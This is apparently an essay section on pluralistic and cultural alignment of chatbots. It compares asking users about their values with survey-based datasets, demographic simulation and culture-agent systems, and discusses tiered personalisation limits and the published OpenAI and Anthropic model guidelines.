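The daughter might be the one who writes, "Dad keeps my passport, but that's normal in our culture." The chatbot shouldn't accuse her father based on one sentence, since some families keep everyone's documents in one drawer. It also shouldn't drop the subject because she called it normal. It can ask whether she could have the passport back if she wanted it, and whether she feels safe. If she doesn't feel safe, it should tell her about a confidential service and warn her that someone who shares her phone may be able to read the chat.

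### Whose limits?

Any such limit reflects somebody's values. The father could object that the chatbot puts his daughter's individual choice above the family's judgement, and that this is what a company in California would do. Psychiatrists face a similar objection. Under the current American manual, they can diagnose prolonged grief disorder only if the grief clearly exceeds the norms of the person's culture. *On the concept, taxonomy, and transculturality of disordered grief* argues that this is not enough, because the rule still rests on the assumption that the disorder exists outside the dozen or so countries and cultures where researchers have studied it.

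The objection is partly right. Moral traditions differ on how long grief should last and how much pressure parents may put on an adult child, and a developer who writes a detailed rule about such questions will probably follow the view of their own culture. But a chatbot with no limits would also take sides. If it helped the father hide the passport, it would be siding with him against his daughter, who shares his culture but disagrees about what it requires.

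Developers can reduce the imposition by limiting what a chatbot helps people do rather than what users may believe. Marek can still believe that his mother guards the house, and the father can still believe that parents choose best. Kleinman and Benson ask clinicians to set their knowledge alongside the patient's explanation, not over it, and a chatbot can do the same in most conversations. When someone could be seriously hurt, the chatbot has to put safety first and should say openly that it is doing so. Some developers already publish such limits. Before settling the less obvious ones, they could ask people in the communities concerned what limits they would set, and they should include daughters as well as fathers.

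## Is asking each user a route to pluralistic alignment?

A father who wants to arrange his daughter's marriage and the daughter who refuses may share a culture and use the same chatbot. Pluralistic alignment aims to serve them both. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that training a model on people's choices between replies treats their differences as noise around an average preference. They define three other ways a model could handle these differences, and asking users helps much more with some than with others.

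### One question, three kinds of pluralism

Nadia, a hypothetical 24-year-old in her first job, asks a chatbot, "Should I give my parents part of my salary?"

Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Nadia would read that many people see regular payments as a duty, others would help only if their parents were short of money, and still others would build up their own savings first.

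Under *steerable pluralism*, the model answers from a perspective someone has specified, such as a culture, a school of thought or a single value. If the specified value is that children owe their parents support, the model helps Nadia work out how much she can afford to give, without debating whether she should.

Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. Suppose 60% of adults in Nadia's country would say yes, 30% would say "only if they need it" and 10% would say no. Over 100 separate conversations, the model should say yes about 60 times. This is useful to a researcher who wants to predict survey results, but the advice Nadia gets would depend on chance.

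For a question *x*, the three definitions are:

- Overton: the model's output is *W*(*x*), the set of all reasonable answers to *x*
- Steerable: the model's output for *x* and *a* faithfully reflects *a*, the specified perspective
- Distributional: P(answer | *x*) is the same for the model as for a population *G*

Each definition requires somebody to make a choice. For Overton pluralism, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they are too generous, a fringe opinion will appear equal to well-supported ones. For steerable pluralism, somebody has to choose the perspective, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broad one can hide differences among the people it is supposed to represent. For distributional pluralism, somebody has to choose the population, and a model that matches it will also repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them.

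A model can also match a population overall while making large errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still correctly predicts that half of the whole population chooses A.

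### What asking contributes to each

A steerable model needs a value for *a*. Cultural prompting sets it to a country, but a chatbot can instead ask the user and use the answer. If it asks Nadia what she is weighing up, she might say something that no country label contains, such as "I want to pay them something, but my brother doesn't and it's causing fights."

Asking also makes it easier to check the result. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model can respond to a label without representing the people behind it. They propose a test that compares the model with real people before and after it receives the label:

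improvement = distance from the group without the label − distance from the group with it

Suppose 60% of a group would say yes to Nadia's question. Without a label, the model's answer is yes 50% of the time, which is 10 percentage points from the group's rate. With the label, its answer is yes 95% of the time, which is 35 points away, so the improvement is −25 points. The label moved the model's answers in the right direction but too far. Finding this out takes a survey of the group, but when the perspective comes from Nadia, she can read the reply and say whether it fits.

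Asking the user is mostly an alternative to Overton pluralism, in which a model lists the reasonable answers to a question. A list suits a user who hasn't made up her mind or doesn't want to explain herself. The two approaches also work together, since a list gives an undecided user something to react to, and her reaction may bring up an option that wasn't on it.

Asking does little for distributional pluralism. Nadia's answer doesn't show what share of people agree with her, and even millions of users' answers would not represent a country's population, because chatbot users who answer personal questions are not a random sample of it. But a model that could identify which questions divide people would be better at deciding when to ask, and the models that Borah and colleagues tested were poor at identifying them.

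### Where the research stands

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to 14 October 2026 and found 70 relevant papers. Only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people whose views would count as the standard. Some covered more than one combination, so the 29 papers produced 38 entries:

| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Countries and regions | Subgroups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
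| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

The zeros in the Overton row mean that no eligible paper examined which answers members of a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. A list of "all reasonable answers" may therefore contain only those that the majority, or the researchers, consider reasonable.

The table has no column for individuals because Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a neighbouring field. They reason that a system could predict perfectly what one user wants without representing any disagreement between people. By this definition, asking each user isn't pluralistic alignment. But a chatbot that asked well and served Nadia, her brother and everyone else who disagrees with her would be serving people with differing values, which is the purpose of pluralistic alignment. The definition is still useful for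 judging evidence. A high average satisfaction score would not show that such a chatbot was pluralistic, because most of the satisfied users might hold the most common view. Developers would have to report results separately for people with unusual views.

Wu and Bodhwani also say that comparing a model's answers with a survey cannot show whether users can steer the model or correct its mistaken assumptions about them. They recommend studying real interactions to find that out. Such evidence is more important for evaluating the approach of asking users than for evaluating the other approaches.

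### Getting values without asking

The main alternatives collect people's values before the conversation starts. The dataset *PLURAL* begins with an international survey of 156,658 people. Its developers kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about habits or facts. They then selected 100 people from each of 20 countries to match the country's mix of sex, age and education. For each person, language models turned the survey answers into invented requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that did not. Developers can use the resulting dataset of about 500,000 examples to train a model towards the fitting replies.

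The researchers trained separate versions of a small Llama model for five countries and scored them on nine cultural dimensions, such as how far a society rewards performance. The trained versions came closer to their countries' real scores, with errors up to 27.7% smaller than those of competing methods. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained versions' replies more representative of their national values.

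But the evaluators had to say which reply was more *typical* of values in their country, not which one they agreed with. The researchers chose this wording because any one person's values may differ from what is typical of their culture. They also picked the 36 questions on which the two models' scores differed most, which made the contrast as clear as possible. The dataset preserves much of the disagreement within each country, but the automated test compared only averages, so it cannot show how well the trained models serve an Indian or a Brazilian with unusual views.

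*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for predicting how opinion divides in a country that has no survey on the question. The system first splits the population into groups by age and gender, plus education, religion or ethnicity where they seem relevant. It estimates each group's size by multiplying the population shares of its characteristics. If 10% of a country's people are women in their twenties, 40% are graduates and 30% are Catholic, it estimates that Catholic graduate women in their twenties make up 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 1.2%, of the population. This assumes that the three characteristics are unrelated, which they seldom are. A language model then invents a typical member of each group and several opinions such people might hold, predicts survey answers for each opinion and averages the answers.

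Across four models and 131 countries, the predictions were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to real surveys than those of an earlier method that gave each broad community a single set of answers. Surprisingly, they were slightly better when every group counted equally than when larger groups counted for more, partly because errors were larger for larger groups. The opinions come from the language model, not from members of the groups, so the variety within each group is a structured guess. The method could help a health ministry anticipate reactions to a vaccination campaign, but it doesn't directly help Nadia because it produces percentages, not advice.

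*Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does produce replies for individual users, using AI agents that each represent a culture. The system converts the user's profile, including their answers to survey questions about values, into a list of numbers, and does the same for the topic of the request. It averages the two lists and picks the agents whose own lists are closest to the result. Another model then combines those agents' answers into one reply. If no agent is close enough, the system uses the nearest cluster of cultures instead, so users who fit none of the available cultures well get a broader approximation.

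In a test with 100 simulated user profiles from 20 countries, a cultural alignment score rose from 0.208 to 0.820. This score is the share of chosen agents whose culture belongs to the regions the system had marked as relevant. The increase therefore shows that the system selects agents as designed, but not that anyone receives better advice.

| Approach | Source of the values | A person who differs from their group | Cost to the user |
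|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | The user's own words | Gets a reply based on what they said, if the model uses it properly | Time, effort and some privacy |
| *PLURAL* | Survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries, rewritten by language models | Gets a reply that leans towards what is typical of the country | None during the conversation |
| Wu and colleagues | Population statistics and a language model's guesses about opinions | May appear in the predicted percentages, but gets no reply of their own | None |
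| Feng and colleagues | A user profile and AI agents that represent cultures | May reach a better-matched agent, or fall back on a cluster of cultures | A profile that the user fills in or the system collects |

### The case for asking

Asking lets users decide what the system takes into account. Nadia, for example, can say whether her faith matters to a decision. If a chatbot instead infers her religion from her name, it may change the advice it gives her for a reason she never sees and so cannot object to.

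Countries do differ, but the argument from differences within groups is stronger than this may make it look. In *PLURAL*, a simple statistical program given all of a person's survey answers identified which of five countries they came from 89.4% of the time. Working out a country from many answers is much easier than working out one answer from a country, so this result doesn't show that someone's country is a good guide to their values.

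Suppose that on each of 41 yes-or-no questions, 60% of people in one country say yes and 40% do in another. If the answers are independent of one another, someone who sees all 41 of a person's answers and guesses the country from the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Someone who knows only the country and predicts a single answer will be right 60% of the time. A chatbot that infers Nadia's country and uses it to guess her view of family duty is making the second kind of prediction.

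Asking also lets users correct mistakes quickly. If the chatbot misunderstands Nadia, she can tell it in her next message. An error about a country in a training set affects every user from that country until the developer trains a new version, and those users can't see where the error came from.

The values people want from an AI system can also depend on what they use it for. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, argue that developers should ask people which values matter for each particular system instead of taking them from a general survey. For example, a person may want a medical system to defer to doctors but not want a writing assistant to defer to anyone. The paper's experiment had GPT-4o answer 72 questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. Less than 2% of its answers were impossible to classify when it had to pick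 an option, compared with between 29% and 40% when it had to write something longer, such as an editorial or a blog post. The similarity of its answers to real survey answers changed much less, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. The results give modest support to the paper's argument, since they suggest that a model's multiple-choice answers are a poor guide to what it will write at length.

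### Four objections

The first objection is that the model still interprets every answer through its training. Nadia may say "family comes first" and mean that she will pay whatever her parents ask. A model with an American outlook may take it to mean that she loves them, and suggest setting boundaries. Some evidence supports this objection. GPT-5.2 often failed to suit its health advice to users even when given a direct statement of their norms. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a dissertation from the University of Washington, reports that the usual training to follow instructions makes models harder to steer towards subjective judgements.

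A chatbot can reduce the problem by stating how it understood the answer: "So you've decided to pay, and the question is how much?" Nadia can easily correct that, but she may not notice a subtler slant, such as a budget that treats her parents' share as a luxury to cut first. Training on values from many countries could help, because a model exposed to many versions of family duty is more likely to recognise hers. The same dissertation describes a training method that improved both instruction-following and steering, so the conflict between them may not be permanent. The alternatives share the weakness, since language models also wrote *PLURAL*'s examples and invented the opinions in *Demographic Pluralism*.

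Asking also unfairly gives users work, and gives some more than others. A chatbot whose default outlook suits most Americans will seldom need to ask them anything. It will have more to ask a user from a country that its training data barely cover, so the people the developer served worst must explain the most. The young adults who designed a chatbot on the US West Coast were already tired of having to explain. Better defaults are the fairest remedy, because each improvement removes questions for everyone it covers. Developers should find out what they can in advance and use questions only for the rest.

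Some users will not answer, perhaps because they are in a hurry, distrust the company or find the question odd. The chatbot can then give an Overton reply with two or three reasonable answers, which requires nothing from them. If the developer later trains the chatbot on the responses users did give, that data may leave out the people who are hardest to serve. The Stockholm questionnaires had the same problem, since they came back only in Swedish. The chatbot would then improve only for users who are willing to answer.

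The last objection is the most serious, and asking better questions cannot resolve it. Tailoring answers to each user does not settle the rules that people have to share. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the three kinds of pluralism by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A chatbot can help one resident write in favour and her neighbour write against, each in terms of their own values, but the city will still have only one set of streets. If each resident hears only arguments that suit them, they may even find it harder to agree.

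Shared rules need a procedure, such as a vote, that people accept even when they lose. AI systems could help by collecting residents' views, but a summary of what people believe does not determine what to do. Wu and Bodhwani treat summarising views and deciding what to do as separate tasks. One system might report opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, another might deliberately give more space to neglected arguments, and a third might favour the option that is least bad for the worst-off group. These systems could reasonably recommend different streets from one another.

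### Who sets the limits on tailoring?

The rules for the chatbot are also shared. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) start by objecting that a few developers and researchers usually dictate how models should behave, which risks excluding many groups. Tailoring models to individuals would shift some of that power to users. But when the article came out, Vidgen said that personalised models are an obvious win "only up to a point", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Large language models (LLMs) getting personal*.

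An earlier version of the work, *Personalisation within bounds*, proposes a three-tier system for deciding where that point should lie. National or international authorities set the outer limits, organisations can add their own, and users tailor the model within both. For example, a law might forbid help with making explosives, and a hospital might stop its chatbot from recommending doses. A patient could still choose whether the chatbot addresses her alone or includes her family, and whether it mentions prayer.

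This arrangement fits elicitation well because it limits what a user's answer can change. The father's account of his family's customs can change how a chatbot helps him write to his daughter, but not whether it helps him hide her passport. The top tier is the weak point, because in a country that punishes homosexuality, a national limit could prevent a chatbot from telling a frightened teenager where to find support. Asking users would not settle which national limits to accept, so companies that operate in many countries would have to decide that themselves.

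### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The two developers' published guidelines have a similar structure. OpenAI revised its guidelines, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The firmest limits are "red lines", which cover areas such as help with biological weapons, terrorism and mass surveillance. OpenAI (2025) introduced them in an earlier version, and the revision did not change them, according to Mowshowitz's detailed comparison in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

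Within those limits, OpenAI wants its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of a request. According to Mowshowitz, a model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question where it can, ask for clarification when needed, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If Nadia says she will give her parents half her salary, the model can point out that she would have no savings for an emergency, but it should not quietly write her a budget with a smaller payment because it predicts she will change her mind.

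Under new guidance, a model should not overgeneralise from earlier conversations and stored memories. OpenAI has also added a default that models follow relevant social norms. This default could conflict with the attention to individuals, since Borah and colleagues found that most models already tend to choose a country's norm over a person's preference. If a model treats regular payments as the relevant norm in Nadia's country, it may press her to pay when she was asking whether she could refuse.

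Anthropic's guidelines, described in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), mostly explain why its Claude models should behave in certain ways, with a few firm rules for especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people on their own terms, to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue.

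The two approaches lead to much the same instruction on elicitation, which is to clarify ambiguous requests. That instruction doesn't cover "Should I give my parents part of my salary?", because the wording is clear. The model lacks the frame in which Nadia will judge the answer, and a model that strongly favors its default outlook may not detect that anything is missing. Training would have to teach it that unstated values can also be a reason to ask.

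Guidelines also describe how a company intends its models to behave, which can differ from how they do behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In both cases, the company writes the outermost rules itself. Answering a chatbot's questions can change the advice a user receives, but it gives her no say in what the chatbot will refuse to do for her or anyone else.
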